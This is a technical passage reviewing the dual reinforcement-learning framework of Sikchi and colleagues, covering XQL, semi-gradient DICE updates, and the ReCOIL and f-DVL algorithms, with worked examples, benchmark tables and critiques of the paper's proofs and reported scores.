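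**XQL** (extreme Q-learning) came from the observation that errors in value estimates tend to follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values. In the dual account, its exponential loss has a different origin. The function $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the reverse KL divergence, whose conjugate is $e^{y-1}$. Put this into dual-V, replace the starting states with the data's states, and hold $\bar Q=R+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ fixed while updating $V$. Up to a constant proportional to $\alpha$, the minimiser in each state is

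$$V(s)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim d^O(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\bar Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big],$$

which is XQL's update. In the one-step example it gives 0.62 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.93 at $\alpha=0.1$, so it moves from near the average reward towards the best one as $\alpha$ shrinks. The constant acts like a fixed payment at every step, which could matter in tasks that end early.

Sikchi and colleagues place about twenty methods in the scheme. Some of the others are:

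| Method | Use | Dual form | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgaeDICE | Reinforcement learning | Q | Semi-gradient |
| ATAC | Offline reinforcement learning | Q | Semi-gradient |
| OptiDICE | Offline reinforcement learning | V | Full gradient |
| OPOLO | Imitation with extra data | Q | Semi-gradient |
| SMODICE | Imitation with extra data | V | Full gradient |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | Imitation from expert data | Q | Full gradient |
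| Logistic Q-learning | Reinforcement learning | Q and V | Full gradient |

The paper's overview lists implicit behavioural cloning as a semi-gradient method, but the paper's proof requires the full gradient. OPOLO and SMODICE can use suboptimal data only under the coverage assumption.

Under this scheme, CQL is an offline version of AlgaeDICE, and XQL is OptiDICE with a different gradient. Sikchi and colleagues believe they are the first to connect both pessimistic methods like CQL and implicit ones like XQL to regularised policy learning.

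### What semi-gradient updates solve

The reductions of IQ-Learn, CQL, XQL and OPOLO hold only under semi-gradient updates. The quantity $\delta_V$ contains $V$ twice, at the current state and at the next one. A full gradient differentiates both, while a semi-gradient treats the target $R+\gamma V(s')$ as a constant and refreshes it later. Semi-gradients often make learning much faster, but dual-V minimises over both appearances of $V$, so freezing one changes the solution it reaches.

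The one-step example has no next state, so we need a two-step example to show the difference. In the data, a robot hand first moves to the handle half the time and to the door panel the other half. Its next action gets a reward of 6 at the handle or 0 at the panel, and the task ends. Let $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, with the $\chi^2$ divergence.

| | Full gradient | Semi-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves to the handle | 75% | 87.5% |
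| Ratio $w$ at the handle | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ratio $w$ at the panel | 0.5 | 1 |

The full-gradient column is consistent, because a hand that goes to the handle 75 per cent of the time visits it 1.5 times as often as the data do. In the semi-gradient column, the ratio at the handle should be 1.75. Estimating the policy's average reward from the semi-gradient ratios gives 0.75, the same as for the data, instead of the true 1.31.

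Two groups, one of which includes Sikchi, Niekum and Zhang, proved the general result in 2025. That group's paper, *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), shows that semi-gradient dual-V learns how much more often the new policy picks an action in a given state, not how much more often it reaches that state. In the one-line proof, setting the derivative with respect to $V(s)$ to zero forces the weights to average 1 over the data's actions in every state, including states that a good policy would avoid. The same calculation on CQL's loss yields a ratio of action probabilities, so dual-Q has the same problem.

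Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) reached the result independently in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and measured its effects. (DICE, short for distribution correction estimation, is another name for this family.) On small random problems, full-gradient OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraints, but XQL and f-DVL (the new offline algorithm from *Dual RL*) did not. On three simulated robots, estimates of a policy's return from semi-gradient weights had typical errors of 88 to 112. A second optimisation that recovers the missing state ratios cut the errors to between 9 and 26. Such errors matter most when a policy must stay under a cost limit, because the algorithm has to estimate the cost from the data. With the correction, Kim and colleagues' method stayed within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks.

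Full gradients would avoid the problem, but training with them works poorly. A full gradient has a forward part, from the current state, and a backward part, from the next state. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODICE*, traced the poor training to the backward part, which can cancel the forward part when one network represents both states. ODICE keeps only the component of the backward part that is perpendicular to the forward part, and it achieved state-of-the-art results when it came out. But Kim and colleagues found that it generally converged to neither kind of valid ratio, partly because the weight on the backward part is hard to set.

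It is less clear whether the wrong ratio hurts the policy itself. Weighted cloning compares actions within a state, so it can work with either ratio. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in the semi-gradient version. The full-gradient solution can give every action in a state zero weight, which the semi-gradient version never does, and the policy then has no guidance in that state. Xu and colleagues see the same property of the semi-gradient version as a fault, because the policy is trained to copy actions in bad states and may generalise from them. Their method repeatedly deletes zero-weight transitions and retrains. It averaged 90.8 on locomotion tasks with corrected ratios and 56.8 with action ratios. However, they attribute much of that gap to broken trajectories left by the deletions, so it is weak evidence about algorithms that train once on the whole dataset.

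*Dual RL*'s claims about loss functions are therefore better supported than its claims about solutions. XQL's updates come from dual-V but do not solve it. Kim and colleagues show that XQL exactly solves a related problem, which penalises the policy for taking unusual actions but not for reaching unusual states.

Sikchi and colleagues point out that the gradient of dual-Q with respect to the policy equals the one that fresh on-policy data would give, even though dual-Q uses only old data. This equality holds once $Q$ has fully solved the inner problem, but practical algorithms alternate small updates to $Q$ and $\pi$, often with frozen targets, so it doesn't describe what they compute at each step.

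### Limits of the framework

Sikchi and colleagues note that the purely supervised approaches do not fit the dual framework. Decision Transformer, for example, trains a network to predict the next action from the history and a desired return. Its loss has no term that maximises return, so there is no constrained problem to take the dual of.

The framework also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so it covers only regularised learning. It assumes a fixed reference distribution, whereas on-policy methods such as PPO measure each new policy against the previous one. Sikchi and colleagues think these methods need a more careful theoretical treatment. The reference distribution also changes when they run their own algorithms online, because a growing store of the agent's experience replaces the fixed dataset. They say the analysis still holds, but each update then solves a slightly different problem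 from the last.

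## ReCOIL and f-DVL: two algorithms from the dual form

*Dual RL* introduces two algorithms built on the framework. ReCOIL (relaxed coverage for off-policy imitation learning) learns without rewards to imitate an expert, using a few demonstrations and a large set of other data. f-DVL (dual-V learning) learns from logged data with rewards, and replaces the loss that makes XQL unstable.

### The coverage assumption

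IQ-Learn's objective averages over the expert's data only, so it has no place for anything else. Yet a robot's failed attempts at a door show what its motor commands do. To use such data, SMODICE and OPOLO rewrite the KL divergence between the learner's distribution $d$ and the expert's. If $d^S$ is the distribution of the suboptimal data, multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm gives

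$$D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^E)=\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{d^S(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)}\Big]+D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^S).$$

Minimising this objective is regularised reinforcement learning on the suboptimal data, with the pseudo-reward $-\log(d^S/d^E)$. The pseudo-reward is higher where the expert's data are denser relative to the suboptimal data. A discriminator trained to tell the two datasets apart estimates the ratio.

Suppose a robot hand can be at the door panel, at the handle, or turning the handle, and no suboptimal attempt gets as far as turning it.

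| | Panel | Handle | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal data $d^S$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expert $d^E$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-reward | $-\infty$ | 0.92 | $+\infty$ |

The reward for turning is infinite because $d^S$ is zero there. The coverage assumption rules out this case by requiring $d^S>0$ wherever $d^E>0$. It still allows the opposite case, the panel, where $d^E$ is zero and the reward is minus infinity. With a single demonstration, most of the suboptimal data are like the panel. A real discriminator outputs large finite numbers in both cases, but the numbers depend more on how the network generalises than on the data, and reinforcement learning then compounds the errors.

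### Matching two mixtures

ReCOIL mixes the same suboptimal data into both sides of the comparison and minimises

$$D_f\big(\beta d+(1-\beta)d^S\,\big\|\,\beta d^E+(1-\beta)d^S\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The two mixtures are equal only when $d=d^E$, so the solution is still the expert's behaviour. The ratio that the dual form has to estimate is now

$$w=\frac{\beta d+(1-\beta)d^S}{\beta d^E+(1-\beta)d^S}.$$

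With $\beta=0.5$ and a learner that divides its time (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) among the three states, the ratios are 1.5, 0.86 and 0.4, all finite. A ratio becomes infinite only if the learner visits a state that neither dataset contains, so the coverage requirement is weaker but still exists. The method also works with any f-divergence, whereas the earlier split relied on the logarithm in KL.

With the $\chi^2$ divergence, the dual-Q version of this problem leads to the loss

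$$\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^S,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[Q(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[(\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

where "mix" is the mixture of expert and suboptimal data. The loss works like CQL's, except that it raises only the scores of the expert's actions, and its last term contains no reward. That term keeps each score close to the discounted score of the next step. It lets the learner recover from mistakes, because an action that leads from the panel back to the handle inherits some of the handle's high score. No discriminator is needed.

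Sikchi and colleagues tested the mixture idea on problems small enough to check exactly. ReCOIL recovered a policy's visitation distribution perfectly when given the policy and data that covered everything the policy did. On a grid where the data covered only part of the policy's route, ReCOIL's estimate was imperfect but much closer than those of SMODICE and IQ-Learn.

### From the theory to the code

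The loss above already departs from the exact dual, because it replaces the task's starting states with the states in the suboptimal data. This makes the scores unstable. Nothing limits how high they can go on expert data, so the code instead uses a squared penalty to pull them towards a cap, $Q_{\max}=200$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 2 at every step forever would give a score of 200. The penalty idea comes partly from the ranking game's bounded targets.

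ReCOIL borrows XQL's exponential loss, clipped at 7, to estimate the value of a good action in each state without scoring unseen actions. f-DVL is designed to replace this loss, but Sikchi and colleagues found that it worked especially well for imitation. The policy then clones logged actions, with more weight on those that score above the state's value. The paper has a sign error in both the squared penalty and the exponential loss. As printed, the penalty would push expert scores away from 200, and the exponential loss would send the value estimates to infinity.

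The paper also proves a performance bound, but for the dual-V version of ReCOIL, which it does not test:

$$J(\pi^*_\delta)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\delta R_{\max}}{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of time a policy may spend outside the two datasets, $\pi^*_\delta$ is the best policy within that limit, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest implied reward. The proof takes $\beta$ close to 1, where the suboptimal data have almost no weight in the mixture. It also assumes that a certain function of $V$ is strongly convex, with curvature at least $\kappa$. This can't be true as stated, because adding the same constant to $V$ in every state leaves the function unchanged, and a strongly convex function is never flat in any direction. Fixing $V$ in one state would remove this flat direction, but the paper doesn't do so, and the case for ReCOIL therefore depends on its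 experiments.

### Recovering a reward

ReCOIL trains without a reward, but one can be computed from its scores afterwards:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')].$$

If the learner matched the expert exactly, this reward would be 0 throughout the data, like IQ-Learn's. The practical loss avoids this. Before the cap is added, setting its semi-gradient to zero gives

$$r(s,a)=2\beta\,\frac{d^E(s,a)-d^S(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta d^E(s,a)+(1-\beta)d^S(s,a)}.$$

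In the door example, if $\beta=0.5$ and the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the suboptimal data, the rewards are −2 at the panel, 0.86 at the handle and 2 for turning it. These values are sensible, but they measure how much denser the expert's data are than the rest, which a discriminator also estimates. ReCOIL's reward therefore contains much of the same information, even though ReCOIL has no separate discriminator network.

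Sikchi and colleagues report that ReCOIL's reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward on Hopper and 0.92 on Walker. These figures compare totals over whole recordings, not the rewards of individual steps, and the recordings come from a mixture of mediocre and expert agents. A reward that only separated the two groups could correlate highly, and so could a constant positive reward, since in both tasks a recording ends early if the robot falls. They write that Pearson correlation is not the right metric, and suggest EPIC, a distance designed for comparing reward functions. They also say that ReCOIL can't be guaranteed to find the expert's exact reward.

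### Finding the expert in a mixed dataset

In the main imitation experiments, each method received one expert trajectory with actions and a large mixed dataset from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data. For the walking and running robots, the mixed dataset contained about a million transitions from a random or mediocre policy and up to 200 expert trajectories, or 30 in the "few-expert" version. For the robot hand, it contained 30 expert trajectories and either human recordings ("human") or a larger set that included data generated by a policy cloned from those recordings ("cloned"). Scores are normalised returns averaged over seven seeds.

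| Task and mixed data | Expert share | Cloning all data | SMODICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, cloned + expert | 0.3% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 102.8 |
| Door, human + expert | 31% | 103.7 | −0.2 | 104.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random + few-expert | 3% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 76.9 |
| Walker, random + few-expert | 3% | 0.7 | 107.2 | 83.2 |
| Hopper, medium + few-expert | 3% | 46.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

ReCOIL had the highest average on 21 of the 26 datasets. Its clearest win was on the cloned Door data, where all six baselines scored close to zero. On the human Door data, behavior cloning on the full dataset did almost as well as ReCOIL. The dataset sizes, which Sikchi et al. list in their later paper, help explain the difference. The human data contain only 6,729 transitions, so the 30 expert trajectories make up nearly a third of the total. In the cloned data, the expert trajectories are mixed with a million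 other transitions.

ReCOIL's score on HalfCheetah with random and expert data is in doubt. The later paper reprints ReCOIL's results and changes only this one, from 80.2 to 47.7, without explanation. At 47.7, ReCOIL would score below SMODICE on that dataset.

It is less clear that these results come from relaxing the coverage assumption. Every mixed dataset contains full expert trajectories, so the suboptimal data cover most of what the expert does, and no test withholds the part where the handle turns. SMODICE also fails on the human Door data, where expert transitions are plentiful. Sikchi and colleagues offer another explanation for such failures, that discriminators overfit when states have many dimensions. They also observed that SMODICE almost imitated the expert on the hand tasks but made mistakes it couldn't recover from, such as gripping the hammer too loosely.

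Results from Xu and colleagues also suggest that the problem is limited data rather than discriminators themselves. They gave a discriminator an additional expert dataset and used the discriminator's output to filter and weight the cloned actions. The resulting method beat strong offline reinforcement learning methods on average.

### Replacing XQL's exponential loss

f-DVL addresses a different problem. XQL estimates the value of the best action in each state with an implicit maximiser, a loss whose minimum lies near the largest logged value. The loss grows as $e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}$, so an action whose value is $10\alpha$ above the current estimate contributes about 22,000, and one bad estimate can dominate an update. The original paper, *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), acknowledges the instability and handles it with rescaling and clipping. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*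 (2024) confirms the problem and replaces the exponential with the first few terms of its power series.

In the dual account, the exponential is a consequence of choosing the reverse KL divergence, so a different divergence gives a different loss. f-DVL minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar f(\bar Q(s,a)-V(s))\big],$$

with $\bar f(y)=\max(y,0)$ for total variation and $\bar f(y)=\max(y+y^2/4,\,0)$ for $\chi^2$. At $y=10$ these equal 10 and 35. The parameter $\lambda$ replaces $\alpha$, and values closer to 1 push $V$ towards the maximum.

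The total-variation version has a simple interpretation. Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero gives

$$\Pr(\bar Q>V)=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0.8$, used for the maze, kitchen and hand tasks, a quarter of the logged actions should score above $V$, so $V$ is the 75th percentile. At 0.7, used for walking and running, $V$ is only the 57th percentile, far from a maximum. Below 0.5, the required fraction of actions above $V$ exceeds 1 and the loss has no minimum, although the paper states its result for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When tuning $\lambda$, the researchers tried only values of 0.6 and above.

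The $\chi^2$ version has a less visible flaw. Its $\bar f$ is zero for $y$ between −4 and 0 but rises again below −4, so very bad actions pull the estimate down. With two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the minimizing estimate approaches 7 as $\lambda$ approaches 1, whereas the paper's proposition implies that it approaches 10. The authors also tried a version that stays flat below −4. They say that their simpler choice performed better, but the flat version has the higher total over the 12 datasets in their comparison, 874 against 862.

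### The D4RL comparison

The benchmark covers nine locomotion datasets, six in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze (AntMaze) and three in which an arm does kitchen tasks. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, is an established method with a similar structure. These are sums of the scores in the paper's tables:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Kitchen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DVL (total variation) | 699 | 348 | 184 | 1,231 |
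| f-DVL ($\chi^2$) | 682 | 320 | 180 | 1,181 |
| IQL | 693 | 378 | 160 | 1,230 |
| CQL | 699 | 304 | 145 | 1,147 |
| XQL, rerun | 689 | 173 | 146 | 1,008 |
| XQL, as published | 725 | 386 | 201 | 1,312 |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that f-DVL outperforms XQL and other earlier methods. The comparison with XQL depends on which XQL scores one uses. They argue that the published scores are the best averages reached at any point in training, while the standard is the average at the end, and they point to a mismatch between the XQL paper's training curves and its tables. They therefore reran the original XQL code and used the average at the end of training. The largest change was on one medium-sized maze, where the score fell from 67.8 to 0.

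The rerun is the fairer comparison because a peak score doesn't reflect a later collapse, and users need a policy that is still good when training stops. The training curves also show XQL diverging where f-DVL doesn't. So there is good evidence that f-DVL is more stable, but only weak evidence that it is better than earlier methods in general, since the total-variation version ties with IQL overall and loses to it on AntMaze.

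f-DVL also helps put ReCOIL's success on Door in perspective. On the cloned Door data without the added expert trajectories, f-DVL scored only 0.9, even though it had the true reward. ReCOIL's 102.8 depends heavily on having expert trajectories to find.

### Later uses and outside tests

The group soon applied the mixture to other problems. *SMORE* (2023) uses it for reaching goals, with a score that depends on both the state and the goal. DILO, by Sikchi et al., learns from experts whose actions are not recorded by matching pairs of consecutive states. If the handle is level at one step and turned at the next, we can infer a good deal about the missing action. DILO therefore needs only a value for each pair, without a discriminator or a model to predict the expert's actions. It trains with ODICE's modified gradient instead of a semi-gradient.

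On the cloned Door data, DILO scored 105.6 without the expert's actions, slightly above ReCOIL, which had them. On Walker with medium and expert data, it scored 77.2, far below ReCOIL's 108.5. Some of DILO's other tests come closer to testing coverage, because the suboptimal data contained no added expert trajectories. In one of these, a simulated arm moves a can. With data from several people, DILO scored 0.64 and SMODICE 0.28, and with machine-generated data the two were level. On a physical robot arm at an air hockey table, DILO hit a moving puck in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for SMODICE and none for cloning with guessed actions.

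Outside comparisons are less favourable to ReCOIL. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) reports that its method did significantly better on ReCOIL's locomotion datasets. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) tested whether ReCOIL and three other imitation methods would both follow an expert's route and reach its goal. In their navigation task, 10 to 50 human demonstrations followed a safe path, while 50 imperfect ones circled the goal without reaching it. The methods often strayed from the path, and strayed more with fewer good demonstrations. Poole and Lee then had a person rate behaviour in the imperfect recordings as good or bad, and added a penalty for choosing badly rated actions. This reduced violations by up to 98 per cent across the methods and tasks, and worked better than giving f-DVL the same ratings as a reward.
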